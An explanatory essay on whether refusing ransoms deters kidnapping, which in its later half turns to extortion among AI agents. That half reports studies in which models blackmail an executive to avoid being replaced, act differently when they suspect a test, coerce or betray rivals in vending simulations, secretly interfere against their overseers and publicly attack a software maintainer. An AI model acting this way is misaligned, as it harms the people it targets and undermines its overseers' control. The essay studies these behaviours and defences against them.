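Suppose a ransom is worth $1 million and a kidnapping costs the gang $200,000, including the risk of prison. The gang thinks it has a 30% chance of being paid, so it expects to gain $100,000. The government then announces that it will never pay. The gang has heard this before and lowers its estimate only to 25%, which still leaves an expected gain of $50,000, so the announcement does not stop the kidnapping. When the government later pays in secret, the gang raises its estimate to 45%, and its expected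 gain rises to $250,000, five times what it was after the announcement. The higher gain would probably attract more kidnappers.

The best statistics concern payments. Brandt and Sandler, and later Brandt and colleagues, estimated how many kidnappings followed concessions. Neither study tested the effect of announcing a no-concessions policy. Brandt and colleagues favour refusing concessions, but they warn, in a passage Jenkins quotes, that terrorists will keep kidnapping Americans and Britons because of their grievances and the publicity, so much of the problem would remain.

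Germany's experience fits the first claim better than the second. In 1975, terrorists kidnapped a candidate for mayor of Berlin, and the government freed prisoners to get him back. Jenkins thinks this may have encouraged another group, the Red Army Faction, to kidnap the head of the employers' association and demand the release of its own leaders. The government refused. Palestinian allies of the group had hijacked an airliner in support, and German commandos rescued the hostages. Three of the imprisoned leaders killed themselves, and the kidnappers murdered their captive. Jenkins records no further kidnappings in Germany, but he links this to the loss of the group's leaders, so it is hard to attribute it to the government's refusal.

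If only the first claim is right, a government that has always refused has a good reason not to start paying, but one that has paid for years should not expect much from declaring that it will stop, at least until it has refused in several cases and hostages have probably died. Jenkins notes that the lack of evidence for deterrence also makes it harder for the United States to persuade other governments to copy its policy. Accepting the first claim does not require a ban, because victims can also make kidnapping less rewarding by paying less and more slowly, as insured victims do.

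### Can a society keep refusing?

Kidnappers will not believe a government's refusal to make concessions if they expect it to give in later. Lapan and Sandler's theory predicts that a government will give in when the hostage matters enough. The Moro case is an exception, because the Italian government kept refusing even though few hostages could have mattered more to it. But Barbieri and Mete think that Italian parties competed much harder over protecting hostages' lives after Moro's death, so this refusal may have made later ones more difficult.

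Voters may feel differently about paying a ransom once they know who the hostage is. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) describes the "rule of rescue", people's readiness to spend almost anything to save a trapped miner while spending far less on road safety that would save more lives. Refusing a ransom is like making a road safer in that nobody knows in advance whom it will save.

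*Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings* (Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier, 2024) tested how firmly Americans support refusing to make concessions. Its three studies recruited 1,547 people in total from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "The government should never concede to terrorist demands" from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

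In the first study, 301 people read a one-sentence description of hostage-taking, rated the statement 4.96 on average, and then explained their answers. About 47% gave reasons against concessions, most often deterrence, and only 10% gave reasons in favour. Another 43% wanted the government to judge each case separately. People who gave only reasons against concessions averaged 6.12, while those who saw both sides averaged 4.14, close to neutral.

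The second study was an experiment in which 417 people read that the United States has a no-concessions policy. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to be told that concessions make a safe release more likely, that concessions lead to more hostage-taking, both, or neither. The table gives the average support for never conceding.

| | Not told about safe release | Told that concessions make safe release likelier |
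|---|---|---|
| Not told about future hostage-taking | 5.50 | 4.46 |
| Told that concessions lead to more | 5.46 | 4.80 |

Support for refusing concessions fell by about a point when people learned that concessions help hostages. It did not detectably change when they learned that concessions encourage hostage-taking, apparently because they already believed it. People given no extra information rated the likelihood that terrorists would use concessions for further attacks at 6.05 out of 7. A government that wants to keep refusing may therefore gain little by repeating the case for deterrence, and news that another country has paid and got its citizens home could weaken public support for refusing.

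For the third study, 829 people read a news story about a journalist whom terrorists would release for $1 million and otherwise kill. Mertes and colleagues varied three details at random:

- **The use of the money.** The terrorists would probably spend it either on more attacks or on their communities.
- **Public opinion.** A poll showed that most people wanted either to save lives whenever possible or to reject terrorists' demands.
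- **A petition.** It urged the government either to pay or not to pay.

Support for never conceding averaged 4.32 when the ransom would probably fund attacks and 3.79 when it would not. People rated this particular payment as more appropriate after reading a poll in which most people wanted to save lives (4.79) than after reading one in which most rejected terrorists' demands (4.33), but the poll made no significant difference to support for the rule. Even people who expected the ransom to fund attacks rated paying it at 4.22, slightly on the favourable side.

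The researchers counted 65% of participants as supporting payment, but this figure includes people who merely declined to sign a petition against it, and many people avoid petitions of any kind. The study's regression implies that only about half would have signed a petition in favour of paying.

Support for refusal was lower in the third study than in the first two, which suggests that it weakens when people consider a specific hostage. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between studies, and the story said that the terrorists kept their promises, which would be in doubt in a real case. The participants were also fairly young and left-leaning. Older and more conservative people supported refusal more, so support for refusal may be higher in the country as a whole than in the samples. None of the studies measured whether public opinion makes a government give in. Mertes and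 colleagues argue from other research that it can, and cite the exchange for Sergeant Bergdahl, which most Democrats approved of.

### Does a ban punish the victim?

Some people would reject a ransom ban even if a society could keep to it, because a mother could be punished for trying to save her child from someone else's crime. Colombia's judges thought this treated the hostage as a mere means to other people's safety. Barbieri and Mete cite a similar criticism of Italy by the scholar Alessandra Montalbano, who argues that the state, to defend itself, made kidnap victims expendable by denying them its protection. A writer in The Conversation goes further, arguing that states have a duty to pay. The argument draws on the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people form a state to stay alive. The writer allows exceptions, for instance when there is no reason to trust the kidnappers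 to release anyone.

The usual reply is that paying a ransom endangers people who had no say in the decision. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen argued this while Somali pirates were holding a Danish couple and their three children. He granted that refusing to pay did great human harm, but thought paying did more because it encouraged piracy. The British government defends its law in much the same way, and the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, points out that this is an argument about consequences. If so, its strength depends on the evidence about what paying one more ransom leads to.

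One way to be fair to both the hostage and future victims is to imagine choosing a policy without knowing which of them one will be. Finkelstein (2016), in *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations*, takes this approach and argues that the case for a ban neglects the captive's perspective. Suppose kidnappers take 20 of a region's 10,000 aid workers and kill two when ransoms are legal, but take 12 and kill four under a ban. The ban would lower an aid worker's chance of being kidnapped by 40% but double the chance of being killed, so an aid worker choosing in advance might reasonably prefer to let people pay.

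That choice leaves out the villagers whom kidnappers shoot with guns bought with ransom money. In *Kidnapped* (*Journal of Applied Philosophy*), Howard considers them more important to the argument than future hostages. He thinks a state's duty to protect its citizens gives it a real obligation to pay, and that the risk of more kidnappings is not enough to cancel it. But a state that pays becomes complicit in the injustices its money funds, so he concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to them. It might do so by spending more to protect the people the kidnappers attack, though nobody can reliably estimate how many attacks a given ransom funds.

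These arguments are mostly about governments, and they make a weaker case for stopping a parent from paying. A ransom ban prevents other people from helping, whereas a government that refuses to pay withholds only its own help. A law can spare families by punishing only insurers, employers and paid go-betweens, but kidnappers could then still collect from the family.

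## Extortion among AI agents

In every case discussed so far, people decided whether to pay. Businesses and individuals are now handing some of their decisions to AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps and can act on or bargain with people and other systems. One agent can threaten another, so an agent's owner has to decide beforehand whether it may give in to threats.

In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026), Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-writing AI that drives most current agents.) Another agent, Alice, announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. This is extortion, because Alice has no reason to buy the advertisements except to enforce her demand. If Bob's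 agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses customers and Alice has wasted $100.

### Models that make threats

The best-known tests of whether models make threats had a human victim. *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes simulations with 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that could read and send emails at a fictional company. Alex learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it with another system and was having an affair.

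In the main version, the researchers had also told Alex to serve American interests, while the company and the replacement system favoured a global outlook. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody could overrule him in time, so blackmail looked like the only way to stop him. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities as Alex. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model blackmailed Kyle.

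| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the models needed a motive, as the theory of deterrence assumes. But the main versions varied what Alex stood to gain and not how likely Kyle was to give in, so they did not test whether expecting a refusal would have stopped the blackmail. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

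Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs it labeled real and 6.5% of those it labeled evaluations.

That makes the lower blackmail rates in later tests harder to interpret. *From 8B to Frontier* reran the test on 22 models, including several from 2026. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs, even after reading that no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%. A reader suggested that the low rates came from models recognising the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did identify the scenario as a test.

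Better training is another explanation. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model from October 2025 to May 2026 scored zero on the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model could not act. They think Claude treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in fiction might.

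Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in three tests, one of them for blackmail. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, hardly ever blackmailed, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A score of zero on a blackmail test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model will make threats in other settings, such as business.

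Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reports that, in a business simulation, Claude Mythos Preview made a competing agent dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut the competitor off to control its prices. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) specifies that this was an earlier version of the model and that the company Andon Labs ran the simulation. The agents managed rival vending machines and were told, in instructions quoted on the web page *Andon Labs*, that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year.

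A threat to stop supplying looks like extortion because a wholesaler normally loses money by refusing to sell. In this game, however, ruining a rival could help an agent survive even if the rival never gave in, so a policy of refusing demands would deter that agent less than it would deter Alice.

Later models have not steadily become less coercive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deceptive and power-seeking tactics, though Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to such tactics, with Claude Fable 5 planning to make a competitor dependent on it and dictate the competitor's prices. A trade report on these simulations, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, notes that the models knew they were in a simulation.

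At least one agent has tried to coerce someone outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected an agent's proposed code change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent inflicted the harm immediately instead of threatening it, and its target was again a human.

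### Models that receive threats

Much less is known about whether models give in to threats. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will pay to spread damaging rumours about him. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the same money baking pineapple pizzas.

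In preliminary runs, some models seemed inclined never to give in, but even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect that this comes from the models' training text, in which a person who makes a strange threat usually has some reason to think it will work. Unlike a kidnapper, who needs a hostage, someone extorting a model that gives in to pointless threats would not need any power to hurt its owner.

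This experiment can't establish how often AI agents would pay extortionists, because the researchers rewrote the models' instructions to make their answers more varied and to discourage them from giving in to pointless threats. The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also far weaker than those of late 2026.

The experiment's main purpose was to test a surrogate goal, a way of making refusal less harmful to the person threatened. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

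The agent must respond to both threats in the same way, or Alice will go back to threatening advertisements. Simply telling a model to do this worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better:

1. The model checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the equivalent ordinary threat.
3. In a separate conversation, the model answers the rewritten threat, without knowing that the original was harmless.

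Training a model on examples matched the two responses slightly more closely than the three-step method did, but it changed the model's behaviour more when money might burn for other reasons. The three-step method changed that behaviour by only about 1% to 5%.

A surrogate goal would leave the number of threats and the payment rate about the same, but refused threats would do less damage. The equivalent for kidnapping would be as many kidnappings but fewer dead hostages. A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent cares about burnt money, so it too depends on a credible commitment.

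### Agents that can read each other's code

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society, drawing on international relations and game theory. A comment on the version published by the Effective Altruism Foundation explains a problem common to both fields. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour a peace settlement later, so its rival may prefer to fight now, even if both sides know all the facts and could divide what they are fighting over.

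An extorter similarly finds it hard to convince its target that it won't come back for more. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors in Andon Labs' simulations, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Bob's agent would have less reason to pay an extorter with that record.

Software agents might solve such problems if each could read the other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the idea to Tennenholtz's 2004 paper on "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting on its own player's behalf. The programs are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

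The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The programs then cooperate. If one player switched to a program that betrays, the other player's program would betray it in return, so neither player has a reason to switch.

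In extortion, however, readable code can strengthen either side. Suppose Alice demands 10 from Bob. If she carried out her threat, Bob would lose 50 and she would lose 2.

| Who commits first | What happens | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's program always refuses, and Alice reads it before choosing hers | Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's program always punishes refusal, and Bob reads it before choosing his | Bob pays | −10 | +10 |
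| Both commit before reading the other's program | Bob refuses and Alice punishes him | −50 | −2 |

If AI agents can read each other's code, Bob's refusal could be more believable than a government's pledge, but Alice's threat would be more believable too. Each side would then have a reason to commit before the other. If both rush to commit, they can end up with the worst result in the table.

More sophisticated programs try to prove what their opponent will do before they act, and people are poor at guessing the results. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some designs cooperate when one would expect them to betray each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) determines the outcome of every pairing in a library of eight programs, using computer-checked proofs, some of them written by an AI. The proofs are reliable,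 but which programs players choose in equilibrium depends on which ones are in the library, so we can't tell from the outcomes whether real agents would threaten, refuse or pay.

A language model is also much harder to read than a short program, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers instead of written rules. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models avoid this problem by writing short programs that play for them and analyse the opponent's code. An owner could similarly let a language model handle the conversation while a simple, readable program controls the money. The owner would still have to prove that this program was the one running.

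### Applying the five conditions

Nobody seems to have measured whether refusing to pay reduces threats between AI agents. Experiments provide some evidence on a few of the five conditions that decided the human cases. For the rest, we can only extrapolate from those cases.

An AI agent is easier to stop from paying a ransom than a family is, because its owner can deny it access to money, while a family can usually find some. Merely instructing an agent not to pay is less secure. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional AI project and interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. An agent that would do this might also pay a ransom against its owner's instructions.

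Bob, the agent's owner, may also want to pay. In Argentina, companies paid ransoms when the government would not. Alice can likewise take her demand to Bob or to another of his agents. Judging from the human cases, an agent's refusal will deter Alice only if she also expects Bob to refuse.

The ability to copy AI agents creates a danger with no close parallel in kidnapping. Oesterheld and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times because a model may refuse on one run and give in on another. If an agent gives in only 5% of the time and Alice can make the same threat to 20 independent copies, the chance that at least one gives in is 64%. If she has her own copy of the model, she can also test threats in private until she finds wording that works.

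Owners could log every payment an agent makes, which would make ransoms harder to hide than they were in Italy. But agents can concede things other than money. In the vending simulation, a competitor would have given in by changing its prices, which would look like an ordinary business decision in a log. Logs would therefore probably be more useful for enforcing a ban on ransoms than a ban on concessions.

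The vending agent might have gained even if its rival refused, as kidnappers who want publicity can. The models that blackmailed Kyle, by contrast, needed him to concede. But if Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude was partly acting out a story, it may not have been weighing its chances of success, and making concessions rarer would not discourage an agent like that.

Some models blackmail less often when told that their actions will be reviewed. In *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of ordinary runs and in 71% when its instructions said that a compliance team would review its actions. DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 94% in both cases. The notice may have lowered GPT-4.1's rate by hinting that it should behave well, not by suggesting a risk of punishment. An agent can't go to prison, so punishment would have to fall on its owner, who may be as hard to reach as a ransomware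 gang.

An extorting agent would also find new targets easily. Guerrillas who stopped targeting diplomats had to plan the kidnapping of an executive, whereas an agent can send the same threat to thousands of businesses at once, so the resources needed for each attempt matter a great deal.

### When threats are cheap

Suppose an attempt costs the attacker 2 and a target that gives in yields 10. As with ransomware, attacks pay only if a large enough share of targets gives in, which here means more than:

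**2 ÷ 10 = 20%**

If software cuts the cost of an attempt to 0.1, the threshold falls to 1%, and attacks would stay profitable unless more than 99% of targets refused to pay. Refusal on that scale would be very unusual, since about a quarter of ransomware victims pay even though most have strong reasons not to.

The threshold rises again if the attacker has to carry out its threats to be believed. Suppose each attempt costs 0.1 and punishing a target that refuses costs another 1. If ten out of 100 targets give in and bring in a total of 100, the attacker spends 10 on attempts and 90 on punishing the rest, so it breaks even at 10%. Threats that cost little to send are therefore most dangerous when they also cost little to carry out, or when targets give in to bluffs.

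So far the attacker can't tell which targets will pay. Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 targets always pay, the other 950 always refuse, and punishing refusers costs the attacker nothing extra.

| Cost of an attempt | Can the attacker tell who pays? | Who receives a threat | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | Nobody | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | The 50 payers | 500 − 100 = 400 |
| 0.1 | No | All 1,000 | 500 − 100 = 400 |
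| 0.1 | Yes | The 50 payers | 500 − 5 = 495 |

When attempts take many resources and all targets look alike, the 950 refusers protect the 50 payers. The payers lose this protection if the attacker can recognise them. When attempts take few resources, the refusers benefit from being recognised, because otherwise they receive threats along with everyone else.

An attacker can profit even with imperfect information. Suppose it has a test that flags 90% of payers and 10% of refusers. The test flags 45 payers and 95 refusers, so about 32% of the flagged targets pay, which is above the 20% threshold at which attacks costing 2 each become profitable. Only five of the 860 unflagged targets pay, or about 0.6%, so the attacker leaves them alone even if an attack costs 0.1.

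AI agents may be good at testing which kinds of target yield to extortion. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes an agent that bargains with a changing population of people and other agents, and sets its offers by measuring how they respond. The study concerns repeated pressure in bargaining and trade, not threats, but an extorter could use the same approach.

An agent that could prove it would never pay would also give its owner a selfish reason to refuse. Much of the benefit of Britain's refusal to pay ransoms in the Sahel probably went to other countries' citizens, but the owner of such an agent would keep more of the benefit. Refusal might then spread without a ban. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested it on agents.

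### Why kidnapping may be a poor guide

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2024) argue in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that AI agents differ in some ways from the agents game theory usually studies, and that these differences create both opportunities and difficulties. If they are right, evidence from guerrillas, gangs and victims' families may not apply to AI agents.

The strongest reason to think that a policy of refusing extortion could work better among AI agents than among people is that a few companies shape how millions of agents behave. A ransom ban has to persuade thousands of families, each making its own decision, not to pay. A developer could train a widely used model to refuse extortion and lower the payment rate across much of the economy at once. A 99% refusal rate seems impossible among people but might be achievable among copies of the same model. If the training fails, however,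 a threat that works on one copy will probably work on many others.

Developers can also train AI agents not to extort, an option police don't have with kidnappers. Anthropic's models blackmailed in up to 96% of runs before training and 0% after, without any change in whether victims paid. This is consistent with the human cases, in which attacks usually fell because somebody acted against the attackers. It suggests training may do more than refusing to pay to prevent extortion by agents that behave badly on their own.

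Such training would do less against criminals who want their agents to extort, because they can choose a model without it or retrain one they can download. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, still blackmailed in 64% of runs when instructed not to endanger people or exploit their private lives. The owners of threatened agents are still people and companies with something to lose, so evidence from human kidnapping and extortion cases is probably a better guide to whether they will pay than to how their agents will bargain.
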